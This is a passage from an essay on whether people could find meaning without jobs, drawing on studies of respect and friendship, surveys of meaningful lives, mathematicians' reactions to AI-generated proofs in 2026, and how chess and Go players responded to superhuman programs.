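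### Respect for what people do

Collier argues from these cases that people don't need work to live meaningful lives, because most people in history have managed without anything like a fulfilling career. They do need the respect of others and a sense of where they fit in. Members of all three groups got these by belonging to a family, a class or a circle of friends. One member's bad behaviour reflected on the rest, so they all had a reason to watch one another and to be careful about who joined.

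A job gives people another way to earn respect. A waitress can earn it by being good at her job, whoever her parents are. She can also pay her own rent, which leaves her free to choose friends because she likes them. Collier takes this last point from Adam Smith and other thinkers of the Scottish Enlightenment, who believed that friendship became freer once people no longer depended on personal allies to survive. Collier expects the older and narrower sources of respect to return if jobs disappear, even if everyone has enough to live on.

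She supports her view of jobs with two sets of interviews. The anthropologist Claudia Strauss interviewed people returning to work after the Covid lockdowns. They had enjoyed the time off, but most were very relieved to be back, and they most liked feeling competent and respected in their jobs. In the early 1970s, Studs Terkel interviewed workers in Chicago, from farm labourers to advertising executives. Many complained of being treated like robots, and they minded the disrespect more than the repetition.

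Other evidence suggests that respect matters more than the job itself. Unemployed Germans became more satisfied when they retired, although their days had barely changed, and in the Rohingya camps people with a job rated their own worth higher than people who got the same money without one. Losing respect explains much of the distress people feel when they lose a job. But this evidence doesn't show that respect is enough for a meaningful life, since a person's neighbours may admire him for something worthless.

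Her account of what jobs offer is too generous. One of Terkel's most unhappy interviewees was a Black assembly-line worker studying for a degree to get a white-collar job he could already have done, so his employer was not judging him only by his ability. Jobs don't end exclusive circles either. In *Talk About Country Clubs*, Sherwood examined how rich white members, many of whom presumably have successful careers, justify keeping other people out. They know that Americans value equal access, and they appeal to other American values instead.

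The weakest step in the argument is the last one, that the clan would return if jobs disappeared. It assumes that only a job lets people earn respect for what they do, but an amateur orchestra can respect a cellist for her playing without paying her, and she can leave if the other members are unpleasant. Courtiers, heiresses and West Enders had little choice about their group because they were born into it. Collier could reply that Ostrander's women had the time and money to become good cellists, and mostly sat on boards instead. That is discouraging, though their upbringing had prepared them for little else, and one said that if you are brought up that way, you can't imagine not doing it.

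### What people say gives their lives meaning

Few people today live as completely through their connections as the West Enders did, but most say that other people are a large part of what makes their lives meaningful. In *What Makes Life Meaningful?* (2021), the survey that Susskind uses, Silver, van Kessel and colleagues asked 18,850 adults in seventeen advanced economies what they found "meaningful, fulfilling or satisfying" in their lives. People answered in their own words, and the researchers sorted the answers by topic. The table shows the percentage of people in five of the countries who mentioned each topic.

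| | Family | Job or career | Friends and community | Hobbies | Service to others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 43 | 43 | 19 | 8 | 3 |
| Sweden | 45 | 37 | 24 | 19 | 3 |
| United Kingdom | 46 | 20 | 24 | 22 | 2 |
| United States | 49 | 17 | 20 | 10 | 7 |
| South Korea | 16 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Median of all seventeen | 38 | 25 | 18 | 10 | 3 |

Family came first in fourteen of the seventeen places. In Britain, both friends and hobbies came up more often than jobs. Italians mentioned work twice as often as Britons, and one Italian man appealed to his country's constitution and said that "without a job it is difficult to have dignity". This difference suggests that people don't all need work for meaning by nature. But some of the variation comes from how much people said. In South Korea, 62 percent mentioned only one topic, which partly explains the low figures there.

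The answers also depend on the kind of job people have. In Britain, 28 percent of people with above-average incomes mentioned their work, compared with 11 percent of the rest. Americans with more education were also much more likely to mention friends, so they may simply have given longer answers. The question mixes meaning with satisfaction, and someone who finds her job satisfying may not think it gives her life a purpose.

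In daily life, company is usually more enjoyable than work. Harford's *The paradox of work* (2026) describes a study in which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the economist Alan Krueger and their colleagues asked nearly 1,000 employed women in Texas to rate how they had felt during each part of a recent day. The women enjoyed sex, socialising after work and relaxing the most, and working and commuting the least.

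People rate work much more highly when they look back over a whole life. In the late 1930s the American government paid unemployed writers to interview older people about their lives. *American Life Histories* (Lagakos, Michalopoulos and Voth, 2025) uses more than 1,400 of these interviews to study what gave the narrators' lives meaning. Elmo Acosta, a former parks commissioner in Jacksonville, Florida, said the biggest thing in his life was helping to get a bridge built. Minnie Marshall, who left school at fourteen to take over her dying mother's job, was a domestic servant in New York and hated the people she worked for.

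Work featured as prominently as family and community. In the Hoover Institution's *American Lives* (2025), a recorded interview, Michalopoulos says work was the most important source of satisfaction for about half of the narrators. Many were proud of having done a difficult job well, such as getting a herd of cattle to the railway alive. Women talked more about family than men did, and much of what they said was sad. They often described leaving school to nurse a sick parent.

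These stories reveal more about whether people felt their lives were meaningful than most surveys of people without jobs do, but they have limits as evidence. Harford points out that the writers collected them during mass unemployment, when work must have been on everyone's mind. The writers had no fixed questions, and some found their narrators through labour associations or in bars. Careers are also easier to describe to a stranger than forty years of evenings with the same friends. However, the narrators' occupations, sex and race closely matched those of older Americans in the 1940 census.

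The researchers also used AI models to read most of the stories, after checking the models against human readers. In slides on an earlier version of the study, Lagakos, Michalopoulos and Voth (2024) reported how often readers agreed with the most common human answer on whether work or family had given a narrator's life meaning. On each topic, a typical human reader agreed 85 percent of the time and the AI about 70 percent. The AI did much better on religion and education. The 2025 paper reports that, under the right conditions, the AI's answers were indistinguishable from people's. Even so, the comparison between work and family depends on the two topics on which the AI had done worst.

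Eden and Piacquadio circulated a summary of the study in the seminar notice *TODAY* (2026) that describes the main finding differently. It says most narrators found satisfaction in what they had produced or contributed to society. Acosta's bridge would count no matter how he came to build it. The researchers think this finding fits the idea that people need to create as well as consume. If so, the stories support a need for work in the broad sense more than a need for a job.

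People who had moved to another part of the country were also more satisfied at the end of their lives than people who had stayed. Michalopoulos doesn't know why. His interviewer, the economist Steven Davis, suspects they were happier because they had directed their own lives, which would support Collier's preference for societies that people can leave. But healthier and more confident people were probably more likely to move.

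### What happens to unemployed people's friendships

Unemployed Europeans often keep up with their friends and family, which suggests that a job is not people's main source of company. They take part less in clubs and in outings that cost money, but Chan and colleagues attribute this largely to poverty rather than to losing the workplace as somewhere to meet people. Poverty would also help explain why the clubs in Marienthal emptied while the one that covered funeral costs grew. An income without a job could therefore restore a good deal of social life.

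Keeping their friends does not make up for everything unemployed people have lost, however. Chan and colleagues cite research suggesting that the long-term unemployed withdraw on purpose to escape stigma, which could be why they mix mainly with one another. If stigma is the problem, meeting more people will not solve it unless those people think well of them.

Collier's argument implies that this should depend on what a person's friends respect. A laid-off lawyer whose friends are all lawyers would lose much of what they admired her for. A West Ender who lost his job would have missed the wages, but he could have gone to his cousin's apartment that evening and been as good a talker as ever.

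## Mathematicians in 2026: curiosity when AI finds the answers first

Curiosity looks like a more dependable replacement for work than company, because it doesn't require anyone's good opinion. A laid-off lawyer may lose her friends' admiration, but she can still enjoy reading about volcanoes. The idea goes back at least to Aristotle. In the *Nicomachean Ethics* he argued that people keep busy in order to have leisure, as they make war in order to have peace, and that the best use of leisure is contemplation, by which he meant thinking about truths for their own sake. Generals and politicians always seek something beyond the activity itself, such as victory or honour, while a person can contemplate alone and for no further purpose, though Aristotle thought companions might help. He ranked amusement lower because he saw it mainly as rest before returning to serious things.

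Aristotle also connected leisure with mathematics, which he believed had begun in Egypt because the priests there had time to spare. Bertrand Russell hoped that free time would let curious people do science. But Aristotle added that people who already know pass their time more pleasantly than those still inquiring. If he was right, mathematicians should have welcomed the machine that gave them the answers in 2026.

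### What psychologists have measured

Curious people tend to feel that their lives have more meaning. In 2007 the psychologists Todd Kashdan and Michael Steger had students keep a diary for three weeks. Those who were curious by temperament reported more meaning on days when they had felt more curious. *The Protective Role of Curiosity Behaviors in Coping with Existential Vacuum* reports a similar pattern in questionnaire answers, where people who sought out new information and took on complicated things had a stronger sense of meaning. The diary study is better evidence because it compares the same student on different days, but a good day could easily make someone both more curious and surer that their life has meaning.

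Shigehiro Oishi and Erin Westgate think curiosity mainly helps people towards a psychologically rich life, a kind of good life they distinguish from a happy one and a meaningful one. *Beyond pleasurable and meaningful*, a study of entertainment, summarises the distinction.

| | What it is like | What helps people to have it | What it leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy life | Comfort, joy, security | Money, time, relationships, a positive mindset | Personal satisfaction |
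| Meaningful life | Significance, purpose, coherence | Moral principles, consistency, relationships, religion | Contribution to society |
| Psychologically rich life | Interest, variety, novelty, changes of perspective | Curiosity, time, energy, spontaneity | Wisdom |

By these definitions, a woman who spends her life on volcanoes may have a very good life without an especially meaningful one. But Oishi and Westgate tie meaning closely to contributing to society. According to Metz, most philosophers count inquiry itself as a standard example of what gives a life meaning. Meaningful and rich lives also overlap in practice. In *The Signature Emotions of a Happy Life*, Oishi and Cha (2026) looked for the emotions that go with each in groups of 158 and 435 people. Passion was associated with a meaningful life in both groups, and with a rich life in the smaller group. Hope was associated only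 with a meaningful life, and grief only with a rich one.

Most people don't put a rich life, one of interest and variety, first. *An Infectious Silver Lining* cites a survey of almost 4,000 people in nine countries, in which 50 to 70 percent in each country said their ideal life would be happy and 25 to 38 percent said it would be meaningful. So at most a quarter in any country could have chosen a rich life, though some of those who chose meaning may find it in research.

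### The answers of 2026

Mathematicians are a good test case because universities pay them to be curious, and AI now finds many of the answers. On 8 September OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) quotes one of the mathematicians involved calling it "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment", after the computer that beat the world chess champion. On 6 October the company released papers on 372 open problems from most areas of mathematics. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that it had fully solved 63 percent of them and solved special cases of another 27 percent. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI, Claude, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about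 prime numbers. The proof was 17 million lines of code for a computer to check, according to *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026).

Some mathematicians grieved. Hugo Duminil-Copin, who won the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, cried on the night of the October release and said OpenAI had "annihilated my field of research". *I Know Why the Mathematicians Weep* (Thompson, 2026) also quotes Steven Strogatz of Cornell, who felt exhilarated on some days and spoke of "enormous grief".

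Others were delighted. In Xena's *To grieve, or not to grieve?* (2026), Kevin Buzzard writes that he wakes up every morning excited about the future of the field, even though he had announced four weeks earlier that Anthropic had beaten his project to write out the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a form that a computer can check. In the summer, a reporter spoke with more than 20 mathematicians for Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* and was surprised at how many were optimistic. On 5 October, Avigad (2026), in *The Future of Mathematics*, still found the tone of the community's responses generally positive. But OpenAI released its 372 papers the next day, and many of the summer's optimists had expected AI to complement rather than replace them.

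Seniority matters too. Baker (2026), in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, calls AI a fantastic tool for him personally, "at this stage in my career". A student has not yet had the chance to prove theorems of their own, as a professor with a permanent post has.

### What mathematicians say they want

Many mathematicians say that theorems were never their goal in themselves. Bessis (2026), in *The fall of the theorem economy*, opens with a remark by the geometer Bill Thurston that the product of mathematics is clarity and understanding. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, calls theorems the residue of the work. Cynics reply that mathematicians have redefined their goal now that machines can prove theorems. Buzzard rejects this, arguing that experts have known for decades that prize-winning results bring new understanding as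 well as a new theorem.

Individual mathematicians have admitted to less noble motives. G. H. Hardy wrote that as a boy he wanted to beat other boys, and mathematics was the most decisive way to do it. When John Conway discovered the surreal numbers, he spent six weeks thinking about how beautiful they were and how clever he had been to find them. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in July 2026, often finds beauty in mathematics but is driven by solving hard problems and being the first to do so, according to Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026). On the day of the award, he announced that he was leaving to work for OpenAI.

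The Hardy and Conway stories come from *Math, Beauty, and Ego* (A.T., 2026), an essay by a British undergraduate. A.T. grieved when OpenAI announced the Navier–Stokes result, and wondered why, since the theorems were as beautiful as before. An older professor who had worked on the same equations replied that contemplating beauty is always marvellous, "but most of us would not be content with pure contemplation". A.T. decided that the grief was partly injured pride, but that wanting to take part and leave a mark was more than vanity. Aristotle, by contrast, thought contemplation the best activity open to a human being.

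Three doctoral students at MIT, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs (researchers in temporary posts after a doctorate) from nearly 60 institutions. They published the results on 29 October. The table uses figures from Romero (2026), *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will*.

| Question | Worse | Better |
|---|---|---|
| How has your chance of staying in academic mathematics changed? | About 70% | 9% |
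| How has your motivation to do research changed? | 77% | 10% |
| Will it be harder or easier to get a permanent job? | 76% | 7% |
| Do you like using AI for research? | 55% dislike it | 31% like it |

The researchers asked about careers and motivation, not whether anyone's life felt less meaningful. A student who expects no job has good reason to leave mathematics even if she is still curious about it. The participants volunteered, and upset people may have been more likely to take part. Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* reports that 81 percent had considered changing their plans, but only 8 percent had decided to.

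According to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026), a Chinese account of the survey, participants most often said they chose mathematics to understand a field deeply or to create or enjoy beauty, with solving problems third. Yet over half would rather leave if the job became digesting and explaining AI's proofs, and about three-quarters would be unhappy if AI solved a problem they had been working on. People who mainly want to understand should find a job explaining proofs easier to accept than people who mainly want to solve problems.

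They may have hidden an ambitious reason behind a nobler one. Money could also explain it, since some participants doubted that anyone would pay many young people to explain proofs, and expected AI to take over that task too. Or they may think that people properly understand a proof only if they have searched for it themselves. One participant compared an AI proof to a bridge between two mountain peaks. Every plank is sound, but someone who has never touched the rock in the valley won't know why the bridge has to be there.

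In Proofs and Prompts' *Who will become the new mathematicians of Math 2.0?* (2026), a doctoral student explains their decision to leave the field, which they say isn't about job security. The student loves spending months on a lemma (a small result on the way to a larger one), failing, going for a walk and trying again, and did not go to graduate school to organise and interpret what machines produce. In Proofs and Prompts' *A Response to "Who will become the new mathematicians of Math 2.0?"* (2026), Álvaro Lozano-Robledo, a professor at the University of Connecticut, urged his tenured colleagues to read the letter because many students think the same way.

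### Knowing, understanding and discovering

Curiosity about a problem can be a wish to know the answer, to understand it, or to be the one who finds it. Until 2026, people who worked on the hardest problems usually got all three together, but Xiaolei Wu, who works on group theory, the mathematics of symmetry, did not. He describes the October release in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026). On the last day of a holiday in China, he woke to find many messages with the same file attached. The file listed almost all the major open problems in his field, with their solutions.

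Within minutes, Wu learned that an object called Thompson's group F lacks a property called amenability, a question he had tried many times to settle with ChatGPT. He also learned that the Eilenberg–Ganea conjecture, about whether two ways of measuring a group's dimension always agree, is false. People who only want to know the answers are better off in 2026 than ever before. But someone who only wanted to know whether Thompson's group is amenable now has to find something else to wonder about. Plenty of questions remain, because OpenAI's model had tried about 4,000 problems and solved fewer than a tenth of them.

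Wu's comment on the second result was "not so surprising, perhaps, but how?" He knew the answer but did not yet understand it, though he still can if he makes the effort to read it. Henry Wilton, writing on the same page, found that the papers vary wildly in quality and expects to need months to check and digest them. Some results offer little to understand. Peter Scholze gives the example of elliptic curves, a type of equation that mathematicians rank by how rich its supply of solutions is. The curve of rank 29 came with a geometric explanation, while newer ones of rank 30 and 31 came only with equations. "We didn't *learn* anything really", he said.

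Other results do teach something. Roman Sauer was stunned to find his favourite trick, replacing one geometric object with another from a distant branch of mathematics, in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that he thought could not be farther apart. He learned from them how widely his own idea applied. Machines may soon write better explanations themselves, which would make this kind of understanding easier to get. Explanations can't replace the intuition that the departing student hoped to gain from failing, but a student can learn just as much from failing at a problem that somebody solved long ago.

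Wu can no longer be the first to settle those questions, but he could still work one out for himself without reading the solution. When Timothy Gowers, later a Fields medallist, was about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, starting with the claim that two cubes never add up to a third. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, remembers studying the gaps between cubes. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 have gaps of 7, 19, 37 and 61, and the gaps between those are 12, 18 and 24, which rise by 6 each time. He found that taking gaps repeatedly between nth powers always leads to a constant, n × (n − 1) × … × 1. He failed to prove the theorem but learned a lot. He didn't know that Leonhard Euler had proved the case of cubes over 200 years earlier.

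It may have mattered that he didn't know. Buzzard mentions a doctoral student who was stuck on a lemma until ChatGPT solved it at the first attempt, which made the student wonder what the point of it all was. *The Dark Night of Mathematics* (Hampshire, 2026), an essay by an aspiring mathematician, dismisses as coping the idea that people can still write proofs for fun. Yet people enjoy crosswords even though they know the setter has the solution. Perhaps it is harder to enjoy a puzzle for its own sake after planning a career around being needed to solve it. Dora Woodruff, one of the three MIT researchers, quoted a young colleague who felt useless.

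Bessis offers some evidence of how much priority matters to mathematicians. He announced what he considers his best theorem on the last slide of a conference talk, without a written proof, and hoped that a younger mathematician would work it out in full. He later realised that by claiming the result he had removed anyone's reason to write it up. The theorem was still just as interesting, and whoever wrote out the proof would have understood it better than anyone except Bessis. If he's right about why nobody would do it, professional mathematicians need credit as well as curiosity to finish a long piece of work.

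### Whether curiosity would be enough for most people

The departing student, A.T. and most of the people in the MIT survey care about inquiry far more than the average person, and many of them lost heart within months. Their distress is better evidence about people who are paid for discovery than about whether curiosity could replace work for everybody, because they had tied their curiosity to a career and a contest, and most curious people haven't. A retired postman who studies the history of canals never expected to discover anything that a professor couldn't, so he loses very little if AI can answer more questions about canals than he can. AI might even answer questions that no professor had time for.

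It is unclear whether many people would live like the postman. Free time and free books were not enough in Marienthal, though the villagers were also poor and dejected. Aristotle's citizens had slaves to free them for thinking, and the courtiers at Versailles had servants but mostly thought about rank. People in the seventeen-country survey mentioned hobbies of any kind far less often than family. All these people had grown up in societies that gave them other things to want, and few had spent years learning to enjoy a hard subject. The evidence suggests inquiry could be the main source of meaning for a minority and a smaller source for many others.

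The mathematicians' accounts also suggest that curiosity depends on other people more than Aristotle allowed. Isabelle Gallagher, who heads the French Mathematical Society, writes in *Slow Maths* (2026) that she contributed a small part to a collective adventure she had believed would never end. Wilton says open problems gave the community structure, a yardstick for progress and long-term goals. That is close to what Jahoda thought a job provides, except that mathematicians built it themselves and can also damage it. DeepTech reports one participant's story of a visitor whose hosts shared a problem they had been stuck on for months, after everyone had agreed to work on it without AI. A few days later the visitor emailed them a complete AI proof. Other participants no longer list future directions at the end of their papers because they fear someone will use AI to solve them first.

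Curiosity may do people good partly because it brings them company. In a study during a Covid lockdown, curious people reported higher wellbeing and more excitement through the week, though no less anxiety. *Curiosity for information predicts wellbeing mediated by loneliness during COVID-19 pandemic* attributes part of the link between curiosity and wellbeing to curious people being less lonely. The study measured wellbeing, not meaning, and sociable people may simply be more curious. But people who find something out usually want to tell somebody. An Italian mathematician had studied the Riemann hypothesis on his own for almost twelve years, with no department expecting results from him, yet he hurried out an unfinished manuscript when Alpöge announced the proof.

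Mathematicians could still share a project even if none of them were the first to prove things. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, want departments to give less weight to priority and publication and more to talks, discussions and teaching. Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, wants mathematicians to decide which mathematics is worth doing, rather than ask what will happen to it as if they were spectators. In a student essay, *A New Consciousness of Mathematics*, Panidapu values the friendships that people make by struggling with hard problems together.

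A seminar that spent a year working through the proof of the Riemann hypothesis would offer regular meetings, a common goal and people who admire a clear explanation. Its members would understand something that almost nobody else did. Most of them would need a salary or a pension, and for the young ones that is at present the main obstacle. With a secure income they could continue for years. If they had joined to understand the proof, the fact that a machine found it first would matter about as little to them as Euler's proof did to the eleven-year-old Gowers.

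## Chess, Go and other games: pride in accomplishment without usefulness

The philosopher Bernard Suits thought that refusing the easy way of doing something was what made an activity a game. Someone who works out a theorem herself instead of looking up the published proof is doing this. In *The Grasshopper*, a comic dialogue that first appeared in 1978, Suits (2005) also argued that people who no longer needed to work would spend their lives playing. If he was right, people could still take pride in what they accomplish even when nobody has any use for it.

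### Suits on golf and Utopia

Golfers try to get a ball into a hole, a goal that makes sense apart from the game. The rules forbid the easiest way, which is to carry the ball there and drop it in. Players accept the rules because there would be no golf without them. Suits thought every game has these three parts. In a passage that The Marginalian (2026) quotes, he remarks that outside games, putting needless obstacles in one's own way would seem irrational.

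Mitchell's *Reconsidering The Grasshopper* retells Suits's story of what happens when players don't willingly accept a game's rules. Ivan and Abdul, two retired generals, can't see why anyone should obey an arbitrary rule, so they cheat at everything. One of them tries to win a chess match with fast-drying glue, and the match turns into a brawl. They conclude that the only contest left for them is a fight to the death.

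The Grasshopper of the title comes from Aesop's fable, in which he plays all summer and starves in winter. To defend his way of life, he imagines a society where machines supply everything anyone wants. Its people travel, talk and lie on beaches until they tire of it, and then start playing games. They even turn their ancestors' jobs into games, building houses by hand for the challenge and doing research for its own sake. Suits argued that little else would be left for them, because nobody would suffer and need help, and once computers knew everything there would be nothing to find out. He concluded that playing games is central to the ideal human life.

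The argument doesn't fully support that conclusion. Games may be what people have left when they need nothing, but that doesn't make games the best thing in life, any more than cards are the best thing in life because a prisoner has nothing else.

Suits also imagined his Utopia collapsing. Its people come to feel that lives made up of games are "scarcely worth living". They persuade themselves that houses made by people are better than houses made by computers, then ban the computers, and after a while everyone believes that carpentry is a vital task. Suits gave no evidence that people would react like this, but if they did, games could not replace work, because the players would need to believe they were useful.

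### Danaher's withdrawal into games

John Danaher, a legal scholar and philosopher in Galway, thinks most people would be better off without jobs, provided they had a decent income. However, *In Defence of the Post-Work Future* (Danaher, 2019) calls it naive to assume that they could then spend their time on whatever they find most meaningful. Machines that could do nearly every job would also do scientific research and relieve suffering, or make both so easy that a person's contribution hardly counted. Automation would therefore take away some of the best things people could have done with their freedom.

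His first answer, in *Will Life Be Worth Living in a World Without Work?* (2017), was that people should integrate with technology and extend their abilities, so that they could keep discovering things and helping one another. He later saw two drawbacks: nobody knows whether the technology will arrive in time, and if it does, it might pull people back into work.

He now proposes that people withdraw instead, leaving curing, discovering and producing mostly to machines and devoting themselves to family, friends and games. He adopts Suits's definition of a game and adds that a game must be trivial, meaning that it serves no higher purpose and the players know this. Winning does not improve the world, earn anyone a living or add to human knowledge, except by accident.

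The added condition rules out some things that people call games. The historian Yuval Noah Harari has described religion and consumerism as games in which people score points for heaven or for status, but believers and shoppers don't think what they're doing is trivial. A pointless office job isn't a game either, because someone who quits it loses her income. In a real game, though, the skill, the friendships and the misery of losing are genuine.

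Danaher's main argument that people could flourish through games is about craft. A chess master and a furniture maker both spend years learning to do something well, and the work absorbs them and gives them a sense of their own worth. Following the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, he holds that skills and virtues only make sense within a particular activity. A person is courageous as a soldier or as a footballer, for example, rather than in general. Almost any activity will do if people pursue it seriously, it isn't wicked and it belongs to a wider tradition.

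Danaher thinks the need to earn money spoils craft, because a furniture maker who competes with factories has to work too fast to use all her skill. Without that pressure she could make every table as well as she knew how. Since nobody needs a hand-forged sword any more, a blacksmith who makes one is already playing a game in every respect except that he sells the sword. Danaher also appeals to Hannah Arendt, who ranked creative action in the company of others above the labour of staying alive, but he gives this argument little weight because it persuades only people who accept her ranking.

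Money can improve craft as well as spoil it. A customer who returns a wobbly chair teaches the maker something an indulgent friend would not, and deadlines help makers finish their work. Chess is a safer example for Danaher, because an opponent will exploit a careless move whether or not anyone is paying.

### Hurka on difficulty

The craft argument explains why people enjoy doing something well, but not why the difficulty should matter. The philosopher Thomas Hurka gave a reason in his 2006 paper *Games and the Good*. To do something difficult, a person usually has to fit many steps into one plan and get the details right. A chess player might give up a pawn so that her rook can reach the far end of the board and trap the king. Hurka compares this with understanding a subject, which means seeing how a few principles explain many facts. If understanding is good in itself, he argues, then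 so is organising many actions under one goal, even when the goal is worth nothing.

Games are the purest case of accomplishment without usefulness, because nobody cares about a ball being in a hole for its own sake. Aristotle thought that when people act for the sake of some further end, the end is worth more than the action. Hurka thinks the opposite is true of games, where all the value is in the process of reaching the goal. On this view, games need not be the best thing people can do. A hard-won cure for a disease is better than an equally hard win at chess, because the cure is also worth having.

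Difficulty can't be all that matters, or Wolf would have been wrong to exclude a life spent copying out *War and Peace* by hand. Hurka answers that copying is laborious but not complicated, because it repeats the same simple step. Complexity is also a reason to rank chess above sudoku, apart from how long people have valued chess.

On Hurka's account, an achievement is just as valuable if a machine can do the same thing better. The plan that trapped the king was just as intricate, and the player still thought of it herself. But a player could accept this and still be discouraged. Chess and Go players have lived with stronger machines long enough to show whether this happens.

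### Chess since 1997

Deep Blue, an IBM computer, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in a six-game match in May 1997. Kasparov kept playing and was still the world's highest-rated player when he retired in 2005. By then ordinary software was about as strong as the best humans, and a free program on a phone now beats all of them.

People still play chess. The website Chess.com announced its hundred-millionth member in December 2022. Many of those accounts must be idle, but the figure still shows that tens of millions of people took up a game at which they had no hope of beating their own phones. It doesn't show that computers made chess more popular, because much of the growth came from the pandemic and *The Queen's Gambit*, a television series about a chess prodigy. People can also watch chess programs play each other at a much higher standard, but far more of them watch human champions.

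Computers have changed how the best chess players play. Analysts who check old games with strong software generally find that today's leading players make fewer and smaller mistakes than earlier champions did. Players also use the software to prepare their openings in such depth that games between equals often end in draws, as all twelve regular games of the 2018 world championship match did. Some players have responded by making the game harder for themselves. Magnus Carlsen, the strongest player of recent years, has championed a version that the former champion Bobby Fischer proposed in 1996, in which the pieces on the back row are shuffled at random. This gives 960 possible starting positions, too many for anyone to prepare, though computers still beat everyone at it. The players added this obstacle because the old ones no longer produced the kind of contest they wanted, as Suits would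 expect of people who play for the sake of playing.

### Go since 2016

In Go, two players compete for territory by taking turns placing black and white stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. More than 200 million people watched. Lee (2024) writes in *8 years later*, a post on Google's own website, that Go players around the world have since used the program to look for new moves and strategies.

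Professional Go players have clearly improved since the match. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021, all from the first sixty moves of each game. KataGo, a program far stronger than any human, estimated how much each move changed the player's chance of winning compared with the best move available. The quality of play barely improved for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016 and 2017, when AlphaGo beat the champions and other strong programs became available.

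Professionals also began to depart from known sequences of moves earlier in the game. In each game, the researchers found the first move that made the sequence different from every earlier game on record. The table compares the quality of these new moves, on the researchers' index, with that of familiar moves before AI.

| | Before superhuman AI | After |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar moves | 0 | +0.60 |
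| New moves | −0.61 | +0.50 |

Before AlphaGo, a professional who tried something new usually paid for it. Afterwards, new moves were nearly as good as familiar ones.

Because KataGo rated the moves, players who had memorised a program's moves would have scored well. To check for this, the researchers left out the 40 percent of moves that matched the program's choice, and found that the remaining moves had improved too. Moves 21 to 50 had also improved, and by then almost every game has reached a position that no one has seen before. The players seem to have learned to think better by studying a machine that none of them could beat.

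Shin and colleagues measured players' skill but not how they felt about it. A more skilful player might well be less proud if she knew that the best ideas had come from AI. It is also unclear how widely the benefit spread. Lee Sedol said in a lecture that AI had widened the gap between top professionals and the rest, because the best players make better use of it (서울신문, *‘알파고 대국’ 10주년 맞은 이세돌 “상위 기사들이 AI 활용 잘 해*, 2026).

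### Lee Sedol and his brother

Lee Sedol started playing Go at five, turned professional at twelve and retired in 2019, at 36. That week he told a news agency that he would not be at the top "even if I become the number one" (CNN, 2019). Five years later, in an interview that appeared in The Star's *Defeated by AI, a legend in the board game Go warns* (2024), he said he had stopped enjoying the game. He had thought of Go as an art in which players express their personalities. AlphaGo had no personality to read, and he compared playing it to hitting a tennis ball against a wall, according to The Asia Business Daily's *It Felt Like Playing Tennis Against a Wall*.

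He gave his fullest explanation in an August 2026 interview with a Korean newspaper, 연 (2026), *알파고로 흔들린 바둑인생... 결국 답은 나만의 생각과 실력*. He said he had expected to lead the development of Go, guiding and inspiring others. He could no longer do that once players had to study what machines did and try to follow, and being a professional had lost its meaning. He said he had learned Go as an art with no right answers, but now everyone was studying from an answer sheet.

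Few people in this debate have talked so directly about meaning, but he is one man looking back after seven years. His reasons have also shifted a little, from not being the best to not being able to lead. At 36, he was also at an age when many champions start losing to younger players. Younger players have since overtaken him, and he describes the gap between himself and Shin Jin-seo, now the best player in the world, as that between heaven and earth, according to *알파고 이후 AI 고도화… 쓸수록 새로운 '인간의 수' 나온다* (장, 2026).

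Lee's explanation fits Danaher's account of games, but awkwardly for Danaher. Go does not feed or cure anyone, but Lee did not think it was trivial, because he believed the best players were discovering things about the game that nobody had known. AlphaGo showed that programs were far ahead in that search. This made professional Go much closer to a game in Danaher's sense, where only the performance matters, and Lee left. Cars have been faster than runners for over a century, but sprinters have less to lose in this way because they do not think of the hundred metres as research.

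Other professionals kept playing. Lee's older brother, Lee Sang Hoon, still competes and trains with AI, although he thinks players are a long way from closing the gap. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo played three games against KataGo with a head start of two stones, which the PC Gamer headline *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* leaves out. According to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), a Chinese news report, the head start put him about 18 points ahead in the deciding game before the first move, with a theoretical 99 percent chance of winning. Yet KataGo had won overwhelmingly against professionals given the same head start, and many experts thought Shin would do well to win one game. He lost the first and won the next two. He had up to five hours for the deciding game, while the program had twenty seconds a move. The organisers had set the conditions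 to make the contest hard but winnable, and the result was news across East Asia. Shin also received 250 million won and a car, so he wasn't playing only for the love of the game.

Lee Sedol has not found a replacement. He has written books, designed board games, lectured at a university and founded a Go school for children with about a dozen branches, but he says he is still looking for his "main" thing. *10 years ago, he beat AlphaGo* (Lee Yoon-seo, 2026) describes Lee Sedol's new television series, *Unemployed Lee Se-dol*, in which he washes skyscraper windows and delivers yogurt drinks. A television producer has reasons to play up his search, but he says much the same in interviews. He seems to have plenty of company, respect and interesting things to do, but these have not been enough so far for someone who built his life around one accomplishment from the age of five. The one-source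 claim should therefore not be taken to mean that a source of meaning is easy to replace.

A nine-year-old at his schools has never been the best player in the building, let alone the world, so a program that can beat her teacher is just one more opponent she can't beat. She can still be proud of defeating someone who beat her last month. The same is true of nearly everyone who plays games. Danaher cites amateurs who turn up week after week with no prospect of fame as evidence that people can play with conviction without reward.

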